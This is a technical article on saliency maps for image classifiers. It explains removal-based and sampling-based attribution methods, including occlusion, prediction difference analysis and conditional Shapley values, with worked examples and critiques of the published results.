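# Pixel-level saliency maps for convolutional image classifiers: how removal and sampling methods work and how they fail

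## Saliency maps and what it means to remove a pixel

A saliency map is an array the size of an image that gives each pixel a score for its effect on one output of an image classifier. It usually appears as a heat map over the image, often with red for pixels that raise the output and blue for pixels that lower it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, framed the task as ranking an image's pixels by their influence on the score of a given class. Researchers have since used the maps mostly for debugging. For example, a map can help reveal that a network identifies a dog only when its owner is also in the picture, a fault that accuracy figures may not show.

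Saliency methods score pixels in two broad ways. Some use derivatives to measure how fast the classifier's output changes as a pixel changes slightly. Others remove part of the image, run the classifier again and record the difference in output. Removal scores have a more direct meaning because they compare two outputs that the classifier actually produced. However, these methods can't remove a pixel without putting some other value in its place.

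### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional classifier takes a fixed-size grid of numbers and returns one score per class. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a color crop of 224 by 224 pixels and scores 1000 classes from the ImageNet photo collection. Its first layer has 96 filters, each 7 pixels square, which slide across the crop two pixels at a time. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by learned weights and adds up the products. Each first-layer neuron therefore depends on a single patch of the crop (Guerzhoy, University of Toronto lecture slides), called its receptive field. Later layers do the same to the outputs of earlier ones, so receptive fields widen with depth until the last layers depend on the whole crop.

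The final layer produces a raw score $S_c$ for every class $c$. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j)}$$

A saliency map explains the output for one target class, usually the predicted one. The map depends on whether that output is expressed as a raw score $S_c$, a probability $p$, or the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score because a class's probability can rise without any change in its own score if the scores of other classes fall. Under softmax, the log-odds equal $S_c - \log \sum_{j \neq c} \exp(S_j)$, which is the target class's lead over all other classes combined.

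Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Drops from 0.99 to 0.90 and from 0.55 to 0.46 are both 0.09 in probability, but in base-2 log-odds the first is about 3.5 bits and the second about 0.5. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) scores pixels in these units. Its measure, the weight of evidence, is the log-odds with a region present minus the log-odds with it removed.

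### The gray square

The simplest removal method, now known as occlusion, was used by Zeiler and Fergus. They covered part of the image with a gray square, ran the classifier and recorded the probability of the correct class, then repeated this with the square in other positions. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square in fixed steps from left to right and top to bottom. The recorded changes in probability form a heat map.

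Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network located the object or just relied on its surroundings, and they printed three examples. The first picture shows a pomeranian with a tennis ball. Covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and if the ball stayed visible, "tennis ball" became the top label. The second picture shows a car. The classifier's output depended most on the wheel, although the strongest feature map (the grid of responses from one filter) in the top convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork. The third picture shows several objects. The strongest feature map responded to faces, but the classifier's output for the correct class depended on the dog.

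They concluded that the model locates objects. Three pictures are weak evidence for that as a general claim, and the same paper shows a top-layer feature map that responds to grass in the background. The occlusion map also depends on the size of the square. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) occluded one image with gray squares of several sizes, and only the bigger squares gave a map that concentrated on the main subject.

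### Why there is no blank pixel

The filters in a convolutional network need a number at every position, so one cannot delete a pixel and close the gap, as one can with a word in a sentence. Removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, called a filler.

Setting pixels to zero is not a neutral way to remove them, even though zero times any weight is zero. Layers also add constants, called biases, to their sums, and a flat patch in the middle of a photograph creates edges where there were none. Zero also does not always mean black. Zeiler and Fergus subtract the average training image from every input, so in their network zero is the average color at that spot, roughly gray, and black is a negative number.

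In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) tested a crude filler by blacking out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and classifying the results with ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The network labeled a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were removed. With half of each image blacked out at random, predictions across the dataset were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network's prediction often changed even when the least relevant patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones.

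They compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles and processes them as a set of tokens, each with its position attached. One can drop a token without replacing it. When large parts of the image were removed, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of the same contrast. So the missing content cannot account for all of ResNet-50's errors, although the two networks differ in other ways besides how they treat gaps.

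Blacking out pixels in a photograph produces an off-distribution image, which is one unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the classifier's output for such an image is hard to interpret. A drop in the class score can come from losing the evidence in those pixels or from the unfamiliar black pixels that replaced them, and the drop alone does not show how much each contributed.

Retraining is one way around this. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches missing, and its predictions then changed far less often. But a map made this way describes the retrained network, which may work differently from the one somebody wanted to debug.

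### Three ways to simulate absence

There are three main ways to fill in removed pixels when the network can't be changed. Let $x_S$ be the remaining pixels, $R$ the positions of the removed pixels, and $f$ the classifier's output for the target class. We need to define an output $F(x_S)$ that depends only on the remaining pixels. The definitions below follow *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020).

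With a fixed filler, one chooses replacement values $r_R$ in advance, such as gray or black, and runs the classifier once:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_R)$$

Independent sampling draws the filler from other images, without regard to the pixels that remain, and averages the outputs:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_R \sim p(X_R)}\left[f(x_S, X_R)\right]$$

Conditional sampling averages too, but draws the filler from what is likely given the pixels that remain:

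$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_R \sim p(X_R \mid x_S)}\left[f(x_S, X_R)\right]$$

A pixel's score can vary widely with the removal method, even for the same classifier and image, as a toy example shows. Suppose each image has two pixels, each 0 or 1, and in the training data the two are always equal, with both values equally common. The classifier outputs the value of the first pixel and ignores the second. For the image (1, 1), the output is 1. Replacing the first pixel with a black filler (0) lowers the output to 0, so the pixel scores 1. A white filler (1) gives a score of 0. Independent sampling fills in 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for a score of ½. Conditional sampling always fills in 1, because the second pixel is 1, so the output doesn't change and the score is 0.

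Covert, Lundberg and Lee argue in *Explaining by Removing* (2020) that only the conditional version agrees with the axioms of probability. If $f$ is the probability of the class given every pixel, then averaging it over the conditional distribution yields the probability of the class given the remaining pixels, which is what "not knowing" a pixel ought to mean. The argument is sound if the classifier's output is taken as a statement about the world. But the conditional version can give a score of 0 to the only pixel that affects the function, which doesn't help someone who wants to find the pixels the function depends on. Nobody has the true conditional distribution for photographs either, so every method that uses it works with an approximation.

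Blur is a popular filler that fits none of the three definitions. A blurred region still depends on the pixels it replaces, and a large, smooth object, such as a mountain, remains visible. Covert and colleagues therefore argue that blurring does not fully remove anything.

### Three choices that fix a method

In the framework of Covert and colleagues, three choices define a removal method: how it removes features (here, the filler), which output it measures, and how it summarizes the many possible removals as one score per pixel or one selected region. They sort 26 methods this way. The seven below all work on images and measure the prediction for the target class, either directly or through a simple function such as the log-odds.

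| Method | What replaces the removed pixels | How it sums up the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A constant, such as gray or zero | Drop in output when one patch goes |
| Prediction difference analysis | Samples conditioned on nearby pixels | Drop in output when one patch goes |
| LIME | A constant, such as gray | Weights of a linear model fitted to the outputs for many masked images |
| RISE | Zero | Mean output over random masks that keep the pixel |
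| Meaningful perturbations | Blur | A small region whose removal makes the output fall |
| Extremal perturbations | Blur | The region of a set size that best keeps the output high |
| FIDO-CA | Content from a generative network | A small region that keeps the output high |

The third choice exists because there are too many removals to report. If $D$ is the set of all pixels and $u(S)$ the measured output when only the pixels in $S$ remain, the simplest score for pixel $i$ is

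$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Removing one pixel at a time from a 224 by 224 crop takes 50,176 removals, while trying every subset of pixels would take $2^{50176}$. Removing single pixels is feasible, but it misses redundant evidence. If two patches are each enough for the prediction, removing either one changes the output very little because the other remains, so both score near zero. This effect is called saturation.

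### Maps computed by backpropagation

Removal methods are usually compared with maps that need only one or a few backward passes through the network. These passes use backpropagation, which carries derivatives from the output back to earlier layers and, here, to the pixels.

- **Gradient:** the derivative of the target class score with respect to each pixel, often as an absolute value. For color images Simonyan and colleagues take the largest magnitude among the three channels.
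- **Gradient times input:** that derivative, with its sign, multiplied by the pixel's own value.
- **Guided backpropagation:** the gradient, except that negative entries become zero on the way back through each rectifier (a unit that outputs zero for any negative input).
- **Integrated gradients:** the pixel's value minus its value in a baseline image, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image.
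- **Grad-CAM:** a coarse map that adds up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by the average gradient of the class score over it, and keeps only the positive part.
- **Layer-wise relevance propagation:** a scheme that starts from the class score and hands it back layer by layer, splitting each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

Saturation affects the plain gradient most. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and the only input gets no credit. The paper introduces integrated gradients, which avoid this by averaging the gradient along the whole path from a baseline to the image. The scores then add up to the difference between the outputs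 for the image and the baseline. But choosing a baseline raises the filler problem again. The paper uses the baseline to represent absence and suggests a black image.

### When a map marks the background

Sundararajan and colleagues also show a map for a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which pixels on the leaf score highly. If the classifier depended on the butterfly alone, the map is wrong and a better method is needed. But the classifier may use leaves as evidence for butterflies, which is a sensible thing to learn from photographs in which the two appear together. In that case the map is correct, and changing the classifier's reliance on leaves might require different training data.

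Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a fault in the model from a fault in the saliency method, or either from artifacts of altering the image. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) says the distinction is impossible to make. That seems too strong, unless the map is the only evidence available.

In work on language models, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. A saliency map is faithful to the extent that it matches what the classifier computes. Measuring how much of the map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object tests whether it matches what a person expects the classifier to use. The butterfly map would score lower on this measure for highlighting the leaf, even if the leaf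 did contribute.

Ancona and colleagues warn that people favor maps that match their expectations. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they compared two maps of an image of a zero. Integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, and occlusion of single pixels did not. A person might prefer the first map, because an empty middle is a good sign of a zero. When they deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions the integrated-gradients ranking had the larger effect. The occlusion map better captured the effect of removing pixels singly, while the integrated-gradients map better captured the effect of removing them together.

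A saliency map can also look right without depending on the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared the maps of several standard methods with the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without using a trained network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector's output can look right because outlining a bird puts marks on the bird, where most people expect them.

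The obvious check for the butterfly is to replace the leaf and see whether the class score falls. Replacing the leaf is also a removal, so the result again depends on what replaces it.

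## Prediction difference analysis: resampling one patch at a time

Prediction difference analysis removes part of an image by replacing it several times with different content and averaging the classifier's outputs. In the butterfly photograph, it would replace the leaf with several textures in turn, so the result would depend less on any one of them. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the method in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008) for any classifier that outputs probabilities. Zintgraf and colleagues later adapted it to convolutional networks.

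### From single features to patches

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko score an input feature by comparing $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of class $c$ given every feature, with $p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})$, the probability when feature $i$ is unknown. They considered three ways to get the second probability. The first is to mark the feature's value as unknown, which only a few classifiers accept. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature, which for photographs would mean training a new network for every pixel. The third is to keep the existing classifier and apply conditional sampling to that feature. The conditional distribution is hard to estimate when there are many features, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko settled for independent sampling. Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling (2016), in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that this works badly for images,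 because a red pixel is very unlikely in the middle of a clear blue sky, however common red is elsewhere. They also doubted that removing one pixel out of tens of thousands would change a network's prediction much.

Zintgraf and colleagues therefore made three changes. They drew the filler from a model of what is likely given the surrounding pixels, removed square patches instead of single pixels, and extended the score to units inside the network. They kept the weight of evidence, one of the measures of difference in the 2008 paper.

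### A Gaussian model of small patches

Conditional sampling needs a model of which pixel values could fill the removed patch. The model can be small if we assume that a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the image. A single model of small patches can then be used at every position.

The method replaces a square window $k$ pixels wide, which sits inside an outer patch $l$ pixels wide. Most of the experiments use $k = 10$ and $l = 14$, which leaves a frame two pixels wide around the window. This frame is the only part of the image that affects the filler. If the window covers a dog's left eye, the filler depends on the fur around that eye but not on the right eye.

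The model is a multivariate Gaussian, which describes a patch by the average of each value and the covariance of each pair of values. An outer patch in color holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 values, 300 of them in the window and 288 in the frame. In 2016 Zintgraf and colleagues estimated the averages and covariances from about 25,000 ImageNet patches. Write $w$ for the window and $r$ for the frame, and split the mean and covariance to match:

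$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_w \\ \mu_r \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \Sigma_{ww} & \Sigma_{wr} \\ \Sigma_{rw} & \Sigma_{rr} \end{pmatrix}$$

By a standard result, the window's values given the frame's values $x_r$ are again Gaussian, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{w \mid r} = \mu_w + \Sigma_{wr}\,\Sigma_{rr}^{-1}\,(x_r - \mu_r), \qquad \Sigma_{w \mid r} = \Sigma_{ww} - \Sigma_{wr}\,\Sigma_{rr}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{rw}$$

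The conditional mean starts from the average patch and shifts it according to how this frame differs from the average frame. The conditional covariance describes the remaining uncertainty and doesn't depend on the frame's values, so one can compute it once and reuse it. To sample a filler, one factors this covariance as $\Sigma_{w \mid r} = LL^\top$, draws a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers and sets $x_w = \mu_{w \mid r} + Lz$.

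Suppose pixel brightness has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 60, and adjacent pixels have a correlation of 0.95. Given only that one neighbor has a brightness of 200, a missing pixel has a conditional mean of 120 + 0.95 × 80 = 196 and a standard deviation of about 19. Independent sampling would draw from the original distribution instead, and would often put a dark pixel in a bright area.

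This model can continue a color or a gradient across the hole, but it cannot generate an eye or a letter. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, object that a Gaussian is a poor model of natural images and that a local frame leaves out the wider scene. Zintgraf and colleagues also expected better results from stronger generative models, which other researchers later tried.

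### The algorithm

The algorithm takes as input the image, the classifier, the target class, the sizes $k$ and $l$, the Gaussian and the number of samples $S$. It keeps two arrays the size of the image, both initially zero. One accumulates evidence and the other counts how many windows have covered each pixel.

1. Make a copy of the image and place the $k \times k$ window in one corner.
2. Find the $l \times l$ outer patch that contains the window, as centered on it as the image's edges allow.
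3. Draw a filler for the window given the frame, paste it into the copy, run the classifier and note the probability of the target class. Do this $S$ times.
4. Average the $S$ probabilities. The result estimates $p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})$, the probability without the window.
5. Compute the weight of evidence from the original probability and this average. Add it to the evidence total of every pixel in the window, and add 1 to each of their counts.
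6. Move the window by one pixel and repeat until it has been everywhere. Then divide the evidence totals by the counts.

Each window gives all its pixels the same credit, so any detail finer than a window comes from the overlap between windows. With $k = 10$, a pixel away from the edges lies in 100 windows, while a corner pixel lies in only one, so its score is noisier.

### From probabilities to bits

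The score in step 5 is

$$\mathrm{WE}_w(c \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})}$$

Suppose the classifier gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.90 for the whole photograph, and the average over ten fillers is 0.60. The odds fall from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of six, so the window's weight of evidence is $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6 bits. If the average were 0.95, the weight would be about −1.1 bits and the window would count as evidence against "ostrich".

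Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. To avoid this, Zintgraf and colleagues apply a Laplace correction, which pulls every probability slightly toward $1/K$:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $K$ the number of classes. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1000 classes, the correction barely affects the ostrich example. It matters more when the classifier is nearly certain, because it lowers a probability of 1 to about 0.9992 and so caps the log-odds at about 10.3 bits. A fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.9995 counts as 2.3 bits of evidence without the correction and about 0.5 bits with it.

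Ten samples also leave some uncertainty in the average. If five of the ostrich fillers gave a probability of 0.95 and five gave 0.25, the average would be 0.60 with a standard error of about 0.12, and the score would range from roughly 1.8 to 3.3 bits within one standard error of that average. Averaging over 100 windows reduces this noise considerably. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference when they took more than ten samples, while Zhou and Kainz found that the estimate fluctuated strongly at small sample sizes. Both findings can be true because Zhou and Kainz measured a single window in one image, before any averaging over windows.

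### Hours of computing for one image

A 10-pixel window has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions in a 224-pixel image. At ten samples each, one map takes 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues report average times on a graphics processor for three ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2014: 20 minutes for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for the 16-layer VGG network. Their 2016 version used 20 samples per window and took half an hour, one hour and five hours, respectively.

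Gu and Tresp (2019) timed the method themselves in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* and got similar figures, 21 minutes for AlexNet and 87 minutes for VGG. Inception-v3, a later network, took about three hours. On a CPU, AlexNet took more than six hours. Running the classifier takes up nearly all of this time. Zhou and Kainz measured about five minutes to draw all the fillers and estimated that running VGG on them would take nearly three hours.

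### What the maps looked like

Zintgraf and colleagues judged the method by looking at its maps and did not test numerically whether the maps were faithful. They chose most of the printed images from a small set to show a range of behavior, and said these were fairly representative. An appendix adds 34 randomly chosen images, with gradient maps alongside.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared fillers using GoogLeNet and two correctly classified photographs, an ostrich and a saxophone. For independent sampling, they took patches from the same position in other images. Conditional sampling gave maps that concentrated more closely on the object. With independent sampling, pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbors also scored highly, most visibly in the saxophone picture. They saw the same pattern in their other images and used only conditional sampling from then on. But a map that concentrates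 on the object looks more plausible and is not necessarily more faithful, because conditional sampling can give a low score to a pixel that the classifier depends on, as in the two-pixel example.

Zintgraf and colleagues varied the window size on AlexNet, keeping $l = k + 4$. Removing a single pixel changed the output measurably, though they had expected no effect. The signs in the single-pixel maps were hard to interpret. Larger windows gave smoother maps in which areas for and against the class were easier to tell apart, but very large windows blurred the maps. They chose $k = 10$ as a compromise. The maps at different sizes differed by more than smoothing, which makes sense because removing a whole patch can destroy a feature that survives the loss of any one of its pixels.

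In a further comparison at $k = 1$ in the 2016 version, Zintgraf and colleagues kept the top 5% of pixels by absolute score. These pixels traced the outlines of objects, while the top 5% from a gradient map lay mainly on the object itself. This is probably because the Gaussian can easily predict pixels inside a smooth surface from a two-pixel frame, so replacing them changes little, whereas pixels on an edge are harder to predict.

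Unlike a map of absolute gradients, these maps can contain negative scores. For a photograph of a cockatoo, GoogLeNet's map shows the bird's face as evidence for "cockatoo" and parts of its white body as evidence against. The second most likely class was "white wolf", and Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that the body counted toward that class.

### Raw scores, log-odds and three elephants

If the cockatoo's body raises the score of a rival class, it lowers the log-odds of "cockatoo", even if it doesn't change the raw score for "cockatoo". To see how much this matters, Zintgraf and colleagues mapped AlexNet's output both before the softmax (the penultimate layer) and after it (the output layer). Raw scores are not probabilities, so for those they used the plain difference between the original score and its average over the fillers.

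For one photograph of an elephant, the top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three maps looked much alike when computed before the softmax, since the same features identify any elephant. They differed sharply when computed after it, and the ears separated the top class from the other two. Images of dogs gave similar results for similar breeds. Someone who wants to know why the network chose one kind of elephant over another therefore needs maps of the output layer, while maps of the raw score are better for seeing what the network responds to in elephants generally.

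Different networks also gave different maps for the same image. In a photograph of a hot-air balloon, the sky mattered more to AlexNet's prediction than to GoogLeNet's or VGG's, which Zintgraf and colleagues tentatively attribute to AlexNet's simpler architecture. For VGG, the basket mattered far more than any other part. VGG's second-ranked class was "parachute", and they presume that the network had learned to distinguish the two by whether a square basket or a person hangs underneath. Replacing the basket with a person would test this, but they did not report doing so. In the 2016 version, a penguin's head was evidence for the predicted class in VGG and against it in AlexNet.

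### Looking inside the network

The extension to hidden layers uses the same idea with different quantities. Let $h$ be the values in one layer and $z(h)$ the value of a unit in a deeper layer. The score of $h_i$ is the activation difference

$$\mathrm{AD}_i(z \mid h) = z(h) - \mathbb{E}_{p(h_i \mid h_{\setminus i})}\left[z(h)\right]$$

This formula applies to any pair of layers, but in the experiments $h$ is always the input image. Zintgraf and colleagues computed a saliency map for every unit in a feature map, then averaged these maps to see what the feature map responds to.

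They did this for three layers of GoogLeNet using a picture of a tabby cat. In the first layer, the maps resembled the output of simple filters such as edge detectors. In a middle layer, some feature maps responded to parts of the cat's face, and in the last convolutional layer, few responded. Across several images, one middle-layer feature map responded mostly to animals' eyes and another mostly to the background.

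### Brain scans

Zintgraf and colleagues also tried the method on MRI scans from 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. Each scan is a three-dimensional grid of about 900,000 values that reflect damage to the brain's fine structure. The classifier was a logistic regression, not a neural network, and converted a weighted sum of the values to a probability. They trained it on 12 slices of each scan, using 70 people from each group, and it reached 69.3% accuracy in cross-validation, where guessing would give about 50%.

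With windows 3 values wide and outer patches 7 wide, one scan took about half an hour on an ordinary processor. Position matters more in an aligned brain scan than in a photograph, so another variant divided the scan into a 20 × 20 × 20 grid and conditioned the filler on the grid cell. This made the maps slightly easier to interpret.

Neuroscientists often display the weights of such a classifier directly. The new maps were less scattered than a picture of the weights and differed from patient to patient, largely because of how logistic regression computes its output. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so replacing a window changes them by the sum of each weight times the difference between the actual value and its replacement. The map is therefore close to the weights multiplied by how unusual each value is for its surroundings. The overlapping windows then smooth the map, and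 differences between patients' scans make it vary from one patient to the next.

Zintgraf and colleagues did not claim that these results were medically valid, but they expected the maps to come closer to the real differences between patients and healthy people as classifiers improve. A map can accurately reflect how a classifier makes its decisions, but if that classifier is wrong in three cases out of ten, the map is a weak guide to the disease.

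### One run per window

Zhou and Kainz made the method about ten times faster by replacing the ten random fillers with one, the conditional mean $\mu_{w \mid r}$. The algorithm then needs one run per window, or 46,225 for the example above.

This shortcut would be exact if the classifier were linear, because the average output of a linear function equals its output for the average input. Zhou and Kainz work backward through the network to check how far this holds. At the softmax, they replace the ordinary average of the probabilities with a geometric mean, rescaled so that the classes sum to one. This equals the softmax of the average raw scores. Convolutional and fully connected layers are linear, so they add no error, but rectifiers and max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small neighborhood) do. If a rectifier's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$,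 its true average output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, but feeding it the average input gives 0. The error is close to zero when the mean is large compared with $\sigma$.

They checked the result on AlexNet with 200 random images and one window position, using the average over 500 sampled fillers as the reference. The error was very close to zero for more than half the images. Using one position limits the test, because the approximation is worst for windows where different fillers produce very different activations, and those windows matter most in a map.

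Their VGG maps were also cleaner than the originals. For a photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, the original method gave its highest scores to a large area of wall, while the new version did not. When Zhou and Kainz replaced the exact conditional mean with the average of ten random draws, the high scores on the wall returned. The same change made only faint differences in four other photographs. They blame the small number of samples, but random errors should partly cancel over 100 overlapping windows and shouldn't have the same sign across a whole wall. It seems at least as likely that VGG responded to the random texture that the draws added to a plain surface.

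The conditional mean is a smooth interpolation from the frame and has none of the variation that real content would have, so the method again relies on a single filler. Zhou and Kainz also tried multiplying the gradient by the difference between the image and the conditional mean, which needs only one forward and one backward pass, but the resulting maps were much noisier.

### Superpixels at several scales

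Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of runs further by changing the regions. They divide the image into superpixels, small connected groups of similar pixels, and remove each one whole. Since the right size is unknown, they do this five times, with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 regions, and average the five maps. This takes 62 runs on altered images, and a map for GoogLeNet took about five seconds.

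They also changed the filler. They take the average color of each superpixel along the image's border, keep the largest cluster of similar colors, and draw the filler from a narrow Gaussian around it, on the assumption that borders usually show background. This filler does not depend on what surrounds the removed region, so the method no longer uses conditional sampling in the sense of Zintgraf and colleagues. The method also sets negative scores to zero, which removes evidence against the class from the map.

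One example photograph shows a Samoyed and another dog on grass. Removing the Samoyed cut the probability of "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, while removing the other dog or the grass had little effect. This is good evidence that the classifier relied on the Samoyed in that photograph, because both dogs were removed in the same way and only one removal changed the probability much.

The numerical comparison is less convincing. Seo and colleagues measured how well each method's map matched the object's shape in 100 ImageNet pictures of objects on white backgrounds, and their method came first overall. However, this tests how plausible the maps look, and superpixels tend to follow object outlines whatever the classifier does. The border color in these pictures is also white, so "removing" the background replaces white with near-white, and the background's score has to be close to zero.

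Gu and Tresp offer another fast variant, which classifies each patch alone to score everything around it and takes about 43 seconds on VGG.

### Calibration and pairs of regions

*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021) focuses more on the probability theory behind the method than on its speed. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the filler gives the probability of the class without the region only if those outputs are real probabilities. A network should be right in about 90% of the cases where it outputs 0.9, but many networks aren't. *PredDiff* therefore first calibrates the classifier by multiplying all its raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy.

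They also replace the weight of evidence with a difference in log-probabilities, $\log_2 p(c \mid x) - \log_2 p(c \mid x_{\setminus w})$. The fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is then about 0.6 bits instead of 2.6. They want the effect of removing two regions to equal the sum of their separate effects when the regions provide independent evidence about the class. Log-probabilities can satisfy this if the fillers for the two regions are drawn independently of each other, but log-odds and plain probabilities do not in general.

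The joint effect is the effect of removing both inputs together, minus the effects of removing each one alone. For example, suppose a function of two binary inputs outputs 1 if either input is 1, all four combinations are equally common, and effects are measured as plain differences in output. For the input (1, 1), removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. Removing both lowers the average output from 1 to ¾. Each input scores 0 on its own, so the whole change of ¼ is the joint effect. This is another case of saturation, which the joint effect measures.

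Blücher and colleagues applied the measure to a VGG network trained to identify bird species, with superpixels as regions. In five randomly selected photographs, the largest joint effects were between superpixels that also scored highly on their own. Pairs that included a randomly chosen superpixel usually had small joint effects. In some of the strong pairs, the two superpixels were far apart, which suggests that the network combines separate parts of the bird. For these photographs they drew the filler from a color histogram, and they left for later work how much the results depend on that choice.

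## What conditional and independent sampling each measure

Independent sampling measures how much the output depends on a pixel's value while the rest of the image stays fixed. Conditional sampling measures how much information the pixel adds about the output beyond what the other pixels provide. The two measurements would be the same if pixels were independent of each other, which is rarely true of neighboring pixels in a photograph.

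### A pixel and its copy

In the earlier two-pixel example, the pixels are always equal, both values are equally common, and the classifier outputs the first pixel. For the image (1, 1), the first pixel scores ½ with independent sampling and 0 with conditional sampling. The second pixel scores 0 with both, because replacing it never changes the output.

The independent scores describe the function correctly, but computing them requires running the classifier on (0, 1), an image that never occurs. Another classifier, which outputs the second pixel and ignores the first, gives the right answer on exactly the same images, so realistic test data could not distinguish the two. Independent sampling gives them opposite scores, while conditional sampling gives them identical ones. Much of the dispute over sampling is about whether an explanation should distinguish between such classifiers.

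### Shapley values

That dispute mostly concerns Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the earnings of a team among its members. For an image, the members are pixels. Start with every pixel removed and restore them one at a time in some order. A pixel's contribution is the change in output when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders. With $d$ pixels, and $u(S)$ again standing for the output when only the pixels in $S$ remain, the value of pixel $i$ is

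$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in $S$ come before $i$. The values of all the pixels add up to $u(D) - u(\varnothing)$, the difference between the output for this image and the average output. Removing pixel $i$ alone from the full image gives only the term of the sum in which $i$ comes last.

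The copied pixel needs only four values of $u$:

| Pixels that remain | Output, conditional sampling | Output, independent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ½ | ½ |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional sampling, whichever pixel is restored first raises the output from ½ to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each pixel comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of ¼. With independent sampling, the first pixel adds ½ whether it is restored first or second, and the second pixel adds nothing, so their Shapley values are ½ and 0.

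Conditional Shapley values therefore credit a pixel that the classifier ignores. The correlation need not be perfect for this to happen. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, work out the case of two normally distributed features and a linear output $\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$. Restoring feature 1 when both are missing changes the output by

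$$\beta_1 (x_1 - \mu_1) \;\text{ (independent)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \left(\beta_1 + \beta_2 \frac{\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2}\right)(x_1 - \mu_1) \;\text{ (conditional)}$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1^2$ are the mean and variance of feature 1 and $\sigma_{12}$ is its covariance with feature 2. In the conditional version, feature 1 takes on part of feature 2's weight, even if its own weight $\beta_1$ is zero.

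### Removing one pixel cannot credit an unused one

Conditional sampling doesn't cause this problem if only one pixel is missing at a time. Let $x_{\setminus i}$ be all the pixels except $i$, and suppose the classifier ignores pixel $i$. Then

$$f(X_i, x_{\setminus i}) = f(x) \;\text{ for every filler } X_i,$$
$$\text{so}\quad f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X_i, x_{\setminus i}) \mid x_{\setminus i}\right] = f(x) - f(x) = 0.$$

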